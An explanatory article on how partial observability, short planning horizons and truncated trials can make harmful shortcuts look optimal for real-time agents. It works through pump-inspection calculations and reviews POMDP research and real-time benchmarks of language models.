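# Partial observability and short-term shortcuts in AI systems that act in real time

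## What does it mean to act in real time without seeing the whole state?

Partial observability means that an agent's observations do not reveal the whole state of the world it acts in. In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes and acts, such as a warehouse robot, a driving system, or a language model clicking through a website. Outside of games like chess, nearly every agent works under partial observability. For example, a car's cameras do not show a child behind a parked van, and a pump's pressure gauge does not show whether the metal has cracked.

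The agent must often act before it learns the missing fact, so it needs a rule for acting on the information it has. Some of these rules are sound, but others earn a high score for a while and do harm later. The mathematics for telling them apart is decades old. In 1965, Karl Johan Åström described control with incomplete information about the state. Operations researchers developed the framework further, and AI researchers later adapted it.

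### The basic terms

The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next and how good that outcome is. For a pump, that includes the motor speed, the pressure in the pipe and any crack in the housing. An observation is what the agent receives at one step, such as a gauge reading or an alarm. The history is the record of all the agent's observations and actions so far, and it grows at every step. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, based on the latest observation alone, the history, or a summary of the history.

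After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to the task. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore of how agents learn by trial and error, describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reward. Designers sometimes count harm, such as collisions or overheated parts, separately as a safety cost, so that they can hold it under a limit instead of trading it against reward.

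The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, so a harm fifty steps away keeps about half a percent of its weight with γ = 0.9 and about 60 percent with γ = 0.99. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) interpret the discounted sum as the reward to expect if the run could end at each step with probability 1−γ. Such a run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. This average serves as a rough planning horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences count in a decision.

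Changing only the horizon can change which action is best. The 1996 survey describes a small environment with three possible first moves, labeled A, B and C here. An agent that adds up reward over the next five steps should pick A, which is worth 6, while B and C are worth nothing. With no fixed end and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the values become 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so B is best. An agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward should pick C.

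### Belief, and how evidence changes it

The standard model of an agent that can see the state is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a function T for the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and a function O for the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state. The agent receives the observation but never the state.

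Because one observation no longer settles the state, the agent has to draw on its history. It need not store all of it. It can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain in the 1998 paper, a properly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule:

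b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state s′ after the action. The factor O weights each state by how likely the observation would be in that state, and the denominator scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a pump has a crack with probability 0.1, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if there is a crack and 0.2 if there is none. No crack opens or closes between readings, so the prediction step changes nothing. The probability of a crack and an alarm together is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability of an alarm without a crack is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a crack is therefore 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. This is three times the initial probability, but the pump is still more likely to be intact than cracked. If the alarm had stayed silent, the probability would have fallen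 to about 0.03. A second alarm after the first would raise it from 0.31 to 0.64 if false alarms occur independently of each other, but would add little information if one loose wire could set off both.

An agent can also learn about its state from its own actions. In an example from the 1998 paper, a robot moves along a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays put if it cannot move that way. At first, the robot considers squares 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. After it moves east and does not see the goal, it assigns them probabilities of 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is in square 4, at the eastern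 end, although every square it has seen looked the same.

Updating the belief requires the functions T and O, which an agent that learns from scratch does not have. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, note that even an approximate running belief takes heavy computation, which makes it hard to run on a robot's embedded hardware. Many systems therefore use something simpler than a full belief.

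### When two states look the same

Perceptual aliasing occurs when more than one state produces the same observation. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) credits the idea to Whitehead and Ballard (1991). *Perseus* (2011), a paper on a planning method for POMDPs, describes the harmful case, in which places look similar to the sensors but require different actions. If a robot should turn left in both of two identical corridors, confusing them does no harm.

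The 1996 survey illustrates the harmful case with a robot that has to get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it is likely to end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. Suppose the robot follows a fixed policy without memory, which assigns one action to each observation. If the action for "hall" is "go east", the robot moves correctly in one hall but not in the other, and it will repeat the mistake every time it sees "hall" again. Kaelbling and colleagues report that any such policy takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer. A small chance of never arriving is enough to make that average infinite, so the robot may still look perfectly competent on runs that happen to lead through the right hall.

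A policy without memory does better if it chooses its moves at random. The best one here goes east in a hall with probability 2−√2, roughly 0.6, and west otherwise. The robot wastes steps but does not stay stuck forever. Finding the best memoryless policy is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. Memory fixes the underlying problem, because the robot can use its previous moves and observations to work out which hall it is in.

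Sinha and Mahajan use the term "agent state" for whatever the agent keeps in memory, provided the agent can update it from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. An agent state holds enough information if it predicts the next reward and the next agent state as well as the full history would. A belief meets both conditions, but a window of the last few observations, a common choice in reinforcement learning, may not. If the window holds ten steps and the alarm sounded eleven steps ago, the agent acts as though there had been no alarm. Memoryless policies still have a considerable advantage when the agent is short of time, because they need far fewer parameters and less computation, as *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) points out.

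### What real time adds

The models so far do not account for the time an agent spends thinking. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call the usual assumption a "pausable" world, in which agent and environment each wait for the other. Simulators usually work this way. According to *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a research robot, they typically let no time pass between reading an observation and applying the next action.

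An agent acting in real time has a deadline for every decision. For *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the agent has finished reasoning. If no action is ready, the game applies a default, which may be the worst move available. In Snake, the default is to continue in the same direction.

The observation is also old by the time the action takes effect. Reading the sensors, computing an action and carrying it out all take time, and *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that only the total matters for the decision. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a total delay of 0.3 seconds moves six metres between the observation and the resulting action. Delay therefore creates partial observability even when the sensors are perfect.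 *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) explains that once the delay exceeds one step, the last action sent is an unobserved part of the state. Anokin and colleagues show that an agent can fill this gap by keeping a list of the actions it has sent since the old observation. The list does not show what else has changed in the world since then.

Current AI systems perform much worse when the clock keeps running while they reason. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 frontier models on 50 games and web tasks. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock paused during reasoning and 14% when it kept running. No model completed more than 44% with the clock running. Slow servers explain part of the drop but probably not all of it, since Claude reached only 30% when the researchers measured time by the amount of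 text generated instead. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds re-checking coordinates for a board-game move that was due within ten seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed bookings for a cancelled cruise, but when an update reopened them, it moved on and left the cruise on sale.

Some of this weakness may come from training in environments that pause while the model reasons. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play Snake. When trained on a pausable game, the model scored 0.02 under the tightest deadline. Training under a running clock raised the score to 0.55. It reached 0.85 when the model also received new observations while reasoning and the deadline tightened gradually during training. These results come from one small model in a simple game, so they are weak evidence that other systems would gain as much.

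### Not shown, not retained, not counted

People tend to say an agent "didn't know" when it does harm that better information might have prevented. "Didn't know" can mean different things, and each needs a different fix.

An agent's sensors may not detect something it needs to know. If no instrument on a pump responds to a hairline crack, the agent can only estimate the probability of a crack, however many past readings it remembers. To find out, it needs another sensor or an action that produces information, such as stopping the pump for an inspection.

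The agent may also have received the fact but not retained it, as with the alarm that dropped out of the ten-step window. A new sensor wouldn't help in this case, because the old one worked.

Alternatively, the score may not count a relevant fact. If the reward is only the volume of water pumped, wear on the bearings does not lower the agent's score, and an agent with perfect knowledge of the bearings would still run them until they failed. A very low discount factor has nearly the same effect, because it gives distant harm too little weight in the score to affect the choice.

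Engineers can help separate these cases by retraining the agent in simulation with the true state as its input. If the harm persists, the score or the horizon is the likely cause. If the harm disappears, they can retrain the agent again, replacing the true state with its complete history of observations. If the harm is still absent, the agent lacked memory, but if it returns, the sensors are the more likely problem. The test is not conclusive, because training can fail for other reasons and a real system may have more than one of these gaps.

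### Shortcuts, reasonable risks and plain errors

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well in the short run or on typical runs because it ignores or guesses at hidden state, but fails or does harm when that state matters. One example is "keep pumping when the alarm sounds", which usually looks right because, with the numbers above, about 69% of first alarms are false.

After the first alarm, an agent that takes a reasonable risk may do the same thing as an agent that follows the shortcut. It estimates the chance of a crack at 0.31, weighs the cost of a stoppage against the cost of a burst pump, and carries on. If the pump then bursts, the decision was unlucky but not necessarily bad, so a single accident is poor evidence of which kind of agent one has. The difference appears when the evidence or the stakes change. At the second alarm the probability is 0.64, and the agent with a belief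 has a reason to reconsider, while the agent with the shortcut keeps pumping.

A plain error, unlike a shortcut, doesn't help even on ordinary runs. In one *Realtime-Bench* game, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and free pavement to the right, but it waited one second and crashed. All the relevant information was visible, and waiting had no benefit.

Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a language model that answers without long deliberation, play Snake. At a critical moment it went for the nearest food, trapped itself, and crashed three steps later. The scores of such quick-reacting agents fell from 0.89 in the easy versions of the games to 0.15 in the hard ones. This fits the pattern of a shortcut, which works well in easy conditions and badly in demanding ones. But the whole board was visible, and the model simply had no time to work out where its move would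 lead, so the example fits the short-run half of the definition better than the half about hidden state.

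## How do hidden state and a short horizon together make a risky choice look best?

An invented example with a pump shows how hidden state and a short horizon can combine to cause a harm that neither would cause alone. The pump is cracked with probability 0.1, and no gauge or alarm shows the crack. An agent must run the pump either fast, for an immediate reward of 10, or slow, for an immediate reward of 6. If the pump is cracked and runs fast, it fails 20 steps later and the agent loses 60. The pump never fails if it is intact or runs slow. Before choosing a speed, the agent can give up 1 unit of reward for an instant inspection that always reveals a crack.

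### The choice when later costs count in full

Without discounting (γ = 1), running fast is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 on average, and running slow is worth 6. Inspecting first reduces the reward by 1, and the agent then runs the pump fast 90% of the time and slow 10% of the time. Inspecting is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.6 on average, so it is the best choice and running fast is the worst.

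An owner who runs 1,000 such pumps fast earns 10,000 and then loses about 6,000 to failures. Inspecting them all first leaves the owner with 8,600 and no failures.

Even without discounting, an agent can get this wrong if it handles its uncertainty badly. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that acting on the most probable state is generally not enough. Here the most probable state is "intact", so an agent that treated it as certain would run every pump fast and never inspect one. The agent in the rest of this example avoids that mistake by using the correct probability of 0.1 throughout.

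### What a discount factor of 0.9 changes

With γ = 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away keeps 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122, of its weight. The failure counts as 7.29 instead of 60, and a one-in-ten chance of it counts as 0.73. Running fast is now worth 9.27. Inspecting is still worth 8.6, because the rewards and penalties that follow it are immediate. The agent therefore skips the inspection and runs every pump fast, including the cracked ones.

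A second agent has the same discount factor, γ = 0.9, but can see the crack. For this agent, running a cracked pump fast is worth 10 − 7.29, or about 2.71, and running it slow is worth 6, so it runs the pump slow. An agent with γ = 1 inspects the pump even when the crack is hidden. The harm at γ = 0.9 therefore requires both the hidden crack and the short horizon.

This is only true for a certain range of discount factors. Let w = γ²⁰ be the weight of the failure. The sighted agent runs a cracked pump slow when

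6 > 10 − 60w, so w > 4/60 ≈ 0.067, which means γ > 0.873.

The blind agent, which can't see the crack, inspects when

8.6 > 10 − 6w, so w > 1.4/6 ≈ 0.233, which means γ > 0.930.

Between 0.873 and 0.930, then, the harm occurs only when both conditions hold. The table gives values below, inside and above this band. Running slow is worth 6 in every row.

| γ | Fast, crack hidden | Inspect first | Fast, crack seen | Blind agent's choice | Sighted agent's choice for a cracked pump |
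|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 9.77 | 8.77 | 7.67 | fast | fast |
| 0.90 | 9.27 | 8.60 | 2.71 | fast | slow |
| 0.95 | 7.85 | 8.60 | −11.51 | inspect | slow |
| 1 | 4.00 | 8.60 | −50.00 | inspect | slow |

Below the band, the agent would run a pump fast even if it could see the crack, so better sensors would not help. A short horizon alone can lead to bad decisions. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) describes a small decision process with no hidden state in which a nearsighted agent takes a route worth 12 in total and misses one worth 21.

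The band depends on the crack's probability, p, and the reward given up to inspect, c. The blind agent prefers inspecting to running fast when w > (4 + c/p)/60, where 4 is the extra reward from running fast. The sighted agent's condition is the same without the c/p term, so that term is the entire effect of hidden state, and the band disappears when c is zero.

If cracks were rarer, the band would widen. With p = 0.02, its upper edge rises to about 0.995, so the agent needs a planning horizon of roughly 190 steps to choose inspection, even though the failure arrives after 20. With p = 0.1, it needs a horizon of only about 14 steps. A designer therefore needs to check more than whether the horizon reaches the hazard. Rare hazards need a much longer horizon because the agent multiplies the discounted penalty for failure by a small probability, then compares the result with the penalty for inspecting,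 which it incurs every time.

### What it is worth to know about the crack

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with a piece of knowledge than without it, before subtracting what it gives up to get that knowledge. An agent that knew from the start whether the pump was cracked would expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Without discounting, the best uninformed choice is to run slow, which is worth 6, so full knowledge is worth 3.6 and an inspection that subtracts 1 from the agent's return is well worth making. With γ = 0.9, the best uninformed choice is to run fast, which is worth 9.27, so full knowledge is worth only 0.33, about a third of what the inspection subtracts.

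Discounting especially lowers the value of inspections because they reduce earnings now, while their benefit is often a loss avoided later. The calculation also favors inspecting by assuming that it takes no time. If inspecting delayed the pump by one step, then at γ = 0.9 the later earnings of 9.6 would shrink to 8.64, and inspecting would be worth 7.64 instead of 8.6.

Engineers use the same quantity to plan the upkeep of bridges, ports and other structures that deteriorate out of sight. Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, treat inspection and maintenance as a POMDP. They define the value of an inspection at one step as the expected value of continuing with its result minus the expected value of continuing without it, and subtract the inspection's price to get its net value. They show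 that an optimal policy always picks the option with the highest net value, counting no inspection as zero. They also prove that information never has negative value under an optimal policy, although it can under the locally optimal policies that are common in infrastructure management.

These theorems take the discount factor as given. The agent that runs uninspected pumps fast at γ = 0.9 is following an optimal policy for that γ and satisfies all of them. A proof that a policy is optimal therefore does not protect against this kind of harm unless someone has separately checked that γ reflects what the owner cares about.

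Andriotis and colleagues also conclude that an optimal agent always takes an informative inspection if it is free. In the pump example, though, the agent at γ = 0.85 would run the pump fast whatever the inspection found. A free inspection therefore has zero value, and the agent has no reason to prefer or refuse it.

*Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) points out that an inspection is worth most when the agent would otherwise learn nothing. A warning sign changes how much an inspection is worth. Suppose the pump has the alarm from the earlier example, which raises the probability of a crack from 0.1 to 0.31 when it sounds once. At γ = 0.9, inspecting beats running fast once that probability is above about 0.304, so a single alarm is just enough to justify an inspection. Without discounting, the threshold would be 0.018,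 so the short horizon raises it by a factor of 17.

Few real inspections are as reliable as this one. In the tiger problem, a standard example that appears in slides for Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. Each time it listens, it loses a small amount of reward and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If the errors are independent, hearing the tiger twice on the same side raises the agent's confidence to about 97%, but it has lost reward twice. A noisy inspection of the pump would also be worth less than the perfect one, so the agent would skip it over a wider range of discount factors.

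A POMDP has no formal distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives forward and learns from the crash that it is in a dead end. Running the pump fast for 20 steps also reveals whether it is cracked, but the agent incurs a penalty of 60 if it is.

### Why agents have short horizons in the first place

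One remedy is to set γ close to 1, and some of the reasons for not doing so are weak. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (2020) gives two reasons for discounting: it converts future money into present value, and it makes sums over an endless future converge. Converting to present value can't justify γ = 0.9 when steps are short, because that implies an interest rate of 11% per step. If a step is one day and money earns 5% a year, γ should be about 0.9999, and the failure 20 days away keeps more than 99% of its weight.

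Designers can also shorten the horizon by accident when they change the length of a step. Suppose engineers upgrade the pump's controller to decide twice as often and leave γ at 0.9. The failure is now 40 steps away instead of 20, and its weight falls from 0.122 to about 0.015. That is below the band, so even an agent that sees the crack runs the pump fast.

A better reason for a low γ is that agents often learn more reliably with one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on planning agents, describes the discount factor as something designers now tune, whereas the classical view treated it as part of the problem. It notes that a lower γ generally makes deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, significantly more stable, even when the goal involves no discounting.

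Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested this on simulated robots trained with PPO, a popular learning algorithm. They tried five discount factors from 0.95 to 1 in the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward. The best setting was always below 1, even though they scored the robots on undiscounted reward. This is partly because the total reward of a long run varies a lot, which makes it hard to estimate. The experiments also suggest that the network has more trouble learning useful internal features when the discount factor is 1.

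This convenience causes problems in tasks with long delays. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) built a task in which a simulated robot must visit 15 zones. Each zone has a deadline that the robot can see, and missing one ends the run. Runs can last 2,000 steps, but with γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.00004 of its value. On one map where two zones were about to expire, the robots trained with γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of them soon failed. Robots trained with γ = 1 and a modified version of PPO went straight to the urgent zones every time.

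The robots' ranking depended on the discount factor used to score them. On undiscounted reward, the robots trained with γ = 1 averaged 16.19 and those trained with γ = 0.99 averaged 14.15. When Li and colleagues scored the same robots with γ = 0.99, the order reversed, with 0.67 for the robots trained with γ = 1 and 1.12 for the others. The modification to PPO did not help at γ = 0.99, so the discount factor probably explains most of the difference. But ordinary PPO did worse at γ = 1 than at lower values, even on the undiscounted score, so a designer who only raises γ may get an agent that has the right goal but performs badly.

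Everything relevant was visible in this task, so, like the bottom of the pump's range, it is evidence only about short horizons. It doesn't show how often trained agents fall in the band where hidden state also matters. Some formal results favour shorter horizons for agents that see little, which makes it harder to say what γ should be.

### Trials that end before the failure

A trial shorter than 20 steps will make the shortcut look best. No failures are recorded in the trial, and running fast scores 10, inspecting first scores 8.6 and running slow scores 6. The true values are 4, 8.6 and 6, so running fast is actually the worst choice.

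More trials of the same length only make the testers more confident in the wrong ranking. After 15 steps with 1,000 pumps, the recorded figures are 10,000 for running fast and 8,600 for inspecting, but about 100 of the pumps running fast have cracks that will make them fail five steps later. Raising γ, even to 1, doesn't help if the agent learns from runs of this length. It will still learn to run fast, because no failures occur during those runs.

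Zhang and colleagues end every run after 1,000 steps and describe such time limits as standard practice. This is reasonable for a simulated robot learning to walk, because a fall usually follows soon after the mistake that caused it, but less reasonable for machines that wear out. Andriotis and colleagues mostly plan as if the structure will operate forever, so they don't have to choose an arbitrary end to its life.

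Long trials can also miss the failure if they include too few pumps. With ten pumps, there is a 35% chance that none is cracked, in which case running fast looks perfect throughout the trial. It takes 29 pumps to bring that chance below 5%. Testers who can't wait 20 steps could instead take the pumps apart after a short trial and count each cracked pump that ran fast as a future failure, but this works only if they already know that cracks matter.

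### When running fast is a justified risk

One might object that the agent at γ = 0.9 has done nothing wrong, because it took the probability of a crack and the possible losses into account and chose the option with the highest expected value. Any agent that acts under uncertainty will sometimes cause harm, and the word "shortcut" would be useless if it covered every such case.

The objection is right about an agent with correct beliefs, the right horizon and a score that counts all the costs. Suppose only one pump in 100 is cracked. Without discounting, running fast is then worth 9.4 and inspecting 8.96. About one pump in 100 will fail, but the owner will still be better off than if the agent had inspected them all. The objection can also hold at γ = 0.9, because discounting also describes a run that may end at each step with probability 1 − γ. If there is a 10% chance at each step that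 the owner retires the pump, only about 12% of pumps will still be in use after 20 steps, so the expected cost of failure really is 0.73 and running fast is the correct decision.

The choice is a shortcut only if at least one of those assumptions is false. The belief is wrong if the agent assumes that 10% of pumps are cracked but has an old batch in which 40% are. At γ = 0.9 it should inspect any pump with a crack probability above 0.304, so running this batch fast is a mistake even by the agent's own score. The score is incomplete if a burst pump also floods the building next door, bringing the total loss to 200. Running fast is then worth 7.57 at γ = 0.9, less than the 8.6 from inspecting. A designer who can't estimate the flood damage could instead cap the permitted chance of failure, and any cap below 10% would rule out running the pumps fast without inspecting them.

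In the original example the belief and the cost are both correct, so whether running fast is a justified risk or a shortcut depends on the horizon. If the pumps stay in service and the owner will pay the full 60 for each failure, γ = 0.9 is wrong and running fast is a shortcut. The agent behaves the same way whether γ = 0.9 reflects how long pumps stay in use or an engineer chose it because training went more smoothly. An investigator would therefore have to find out why γ was set to 0.9.

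## Does seeing less make it sensible to plan less far ahead?

In the pump example, hiding the crack raised the discount factor the agent needed to make the right choice. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, argue nearly the opposite, that a shorter planning horizon may do little harm or even help when an agent sees little of the state. If that held in general, many of the short horizons that engineers choose for convenience would be sensible. They support the argument with a theorem, an experiment with 10,000 random decision problems, and a simulated balancing task. It extends earlier work on agents with too little data, which is the easier place to start.

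### How a short horizon can make up for scarce data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate two discount factors that people often treat as one. The evaluation discount factor is part of the task and is used to judge how good a policy is. The planning discount factor is a setting of the algorithm, which the designer can make lower than the evaluation discount factor. If the agent had a perfect model of its environment, the only reason to lower it would be to save computation.

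Most agents have to estimate the model from data. An agent may have tried an action five times and, by luck, landed in a good state every time. If it plans far ahead, its plans will rely on that luck continuing. This is overfitting, which means tailoring a rule to accidents in the data. An agent with γ = 0 looks only at the immediate reward, so errors about where actions lead cannot affect its choices.

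Jiang and colleagues make this precise by counting policies. They fix the rewards, let the transition probabilities vary freely, and ask how many policies could be optimal for a given γ. With γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it is at least |A|^(|S| − 2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A low γ therefore rules out many policies that could otherwise look good because of noise in the data.

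They also prove an upper limit on the planning loss, which is the value the agent loses, in the worst starting state, by following the policy it found instead of the best one. The limit is the sum of two terms, one of which shrinks as the planning discount factor approaches the evaluation discount factor. The other grows with the planning discount factor but shrinks as data accumulates. The best planning discount factor should therefore be an intermediate value that rises with the amount of data.

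The limit is too loose to be useful for choosing a planning discount factor. For example, consider a problem with ten states, two actions, 20 samples of each action in each state, and rewards of at most 1. With an evaluation discount factor of 0.99 and a planning discount factor of 0.9, the limit at 95% confidence is above 170, although no policy can lose more than 100. The limit explains the direction of the effect, but its size has to be measured in experiments.

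In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions and set the evaluation discount factor at 0.99. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65. An agent judged over roughly a hundred steps therefore did best, on average, by planning about three steps ahead or fewer.

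The same pattern appeared in RockSample, a standard POMDP in which a robot on a grid must work out which rocks are worth collecting. The agent had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of imagined futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth rose as the number of samples went from 5,000 to 100,000. The rocks' quality was hidden, but the experiment varied only the amount of computation, not how much the robot could see. The result supports shorter plans for agents with rough models, but it leaves open whether seeing less is itself a reason to plan less far ahead.

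### Bias, variance and the Blackwell discount factor

Before considering partial observability, Lefebvre and Durand define what a "short" planning horizon is short relative to. They use the Blackwell discount factor, written B here. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a factor, beyond which the best policy stops changing. An agent that plans with any γ from B upward chooses the same policy as one that looks arbitrarily far ahead. If B is 0.6, for example, planning with 0.99 brings no benefit over planning with 0.6 and may make overfitting worse.

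Lefebvre and Durand then show that the planning loss is at most the sum of two terms, bias and variance. Bias is the loss from planning with a γ below B in a correct model. Variance is the further loss from planning with the same γ in a model estimated from data. Bias is zero once γ reaches B, and variance tends to zero as data accumulates.

The size of the bias depends on two properties of the problem, which they take from Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*:

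- Action variation, δ, measures how much the choice of action can affect the next state. For each pair of actions in a state, one adds up the differences between their probabilities of leading to each next state, and δ is the largest such total. If one action leads to two states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and another with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the total is 0.6. The maximum is 2.
- Value-function variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states when the agent acts optimally. If it is low, it matters little where the agent finds itself.

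The bias then satisfies

bias ≤ (δ/2) × κ × (B − γ) / [(1 − B) × (1 − B(1 − δ/2))]

If δ is zero, the agent cannot influence what happens next, so the bias is zero and the agent may as well maximise its immediate reward. With B = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and κ = 1, the limit on the bias is 3.6 when δ = 1 and 2.1 when δ = 0.2. Lefebvre and Durand tighten the formula by measuring δ only in states where the short-sighted and far-sighted policies disagree. They also prove a similar limit on the variance, which tends to be lower in problems where these quantities are small.

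Their measure of bias can be small even when the loss is large, because it discounts later rewards by B rather than by the discount factor the owner cares about. B is the lowest discount factor that still produces the far-sighted policy, so at B the far-sighted and short-sighted policies may be worth nearly the same. With the pump's crack hidden, B is about 0.93, so an agent that planned with γ = 0.9 would have almost no bias by this measure and still burst one pump in ten.

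### What hidden state does to these quantities

Theorem 2 in the paper compares δ and κ for an agent that sees the state and one that must rely on a summary of its history. Action variation is the same or lower for the second agent. When an agent cannot tell two states apart, the expected result of an action is an average of what it would do in each state, and these averages differ less from one action to another than the individual outcomes do. Lefebvre and Durand interpret this as a loss of control, in which the less the agent sees, the less its choice of action appears to affect what comes next.

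The result for value-function variation has a condition attached:

κ(summary) ≤ (D/2) × (κ(state) + Δ)

D is the largest distance between the beliefs that go with any two summaries, and it is at most 2. Δ is a limit on how much value the agent loses in any state by acting on its summary instead of the true state. If Δ is close to zero, κ is no larger for the agent with the summary, and it is smaller if D is below 2. Lefebvre and Durand note that D is often exactly 2, in which case the formula does not guarantee any reduction.

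Δ is also the key quantity for anyone worried about shortcuts. It is small when the agent does nearly as well without the hidden facts as with them. The theorem is therefore least reassuring about problems where the hidden state matters a great deal, which are the problems where shortcuts do damage.

Even when Δ is small, the theorem lowers only an upper bound on the bias, which does not prove that the bias itself is lower. Bias is also measured against the best policy available to an agent with the same sensors, so the baseline changes when the sensors do. A blind agent can therefore have no bias and still do far worse than a sighted one.

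### Ten thousand random problems

To see how the Blackwell discount factor behaves in practice, Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action in each state led to one of three possible next states, with random probabilities, and earned a random reward between 0 and 1. They made six versions of each problem, with 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinct observations. With ten, the agent saw the state exactly, with four it couldn't tell some states apart, and with one it learned nothing about the state from observing. To find B for each version, they lowered γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the best policy changed.

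B tended to fall as the number of observations fell. With a single observation, B was zero, so an agent that cared only about its next reward chose as well as any other. Planning with a low γ also introduced less bias on average with fewer observations. Lefebvre and Durand conclude that designers should take short planning horizons more seriously, since most real problems are partially observable.

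The result for one observation follows from the set-up. If every state looks the same and the agent keeps no memory, every action leads to the same observation. In the model, nothing the agent does can change its future, so the action with the highest average reward is best at every γ. The versions with two to eight observations are more informative because the set-up does not determine their results in advance.

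Planning only a short way ahead also did little harm in these problems. In the published figure, the scale for average bias ends at 0.04, so Lefebvre and Durand found average losses of at most about 4% of the achievable value, even for an agent that saw everything and planned only one step ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1 and random transitions, a bad choice loses little reward immediately, and its effects probably fade within a few steps. None of the 10,000 problems could include a rare, late failure like the pump's.

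Action variation fell under partial observability, as the theorem requires. Value-function variation tended to fall too, but when γ was close to 1 it was sometimes higher than under full observability. Lefebvre and Durand attribute this to a large Δ. Their data therefore include cases at long horizons where hidden state mattered enough to break the pattern.

### Balancing a pole with noisy sensors

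The other experiment uses Cartpole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step until the run ends, up to 500 steps. Lefebvre and Durand trained agents with PPO, using discount factors of 0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 1 to the readings of position, speed and angle. They trained ten agents for each of the 15 combinations of discount factor and noise level, then tested each of the 150 agents on 100 starting conditions it had not met in training.

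The longest horizon worked best when the readings were perfect, but some shorter horizons did better with noise of 0.1. With noise of 1, the agents failed to learn the task at any discount factor. A run ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, and noise of 0.1 radians is already about 6 degrees. At ten times that level, the readings carry almost no information about which way the pole is falling, and no choice of horizon can make up for that.

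The middle case is the best evidence in the paper that a shorter horizon can help a trained agent with poor sensors. Lefebvre and Durand attribute the benefit to lower bias, but the experiment cannot separate bias from variance. The shorter horizon may help instead because noisy readings make long-run reward harder to estimate during training, and Zhang and colleagues found that PPO agents can do better with a lower γ even when their sensors are perfect. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes a finite number of states but a cart's position varies continuously.

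Cartpole also suits short-horizon planning, because a bad push shows up in the pole's angle almost at once and the agent loses the rest of its reward whenever the pole falls. A horizon of about four steps (γ = 0.73) may be enough to connect the push with the fall. The task has nothing like a fault that stays hidden while the agent keeps receiving reward.

### When the agent's own actions decide the hidden state

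The random-problem experiment relies on the assumption that states that look alike are equally likely, whatever the agent has just done. This assumption matters more than the range of rewards because, in many problems, the agent's actions determine which of the look-alike states it is in, and the assumption leaves out part of that influence.

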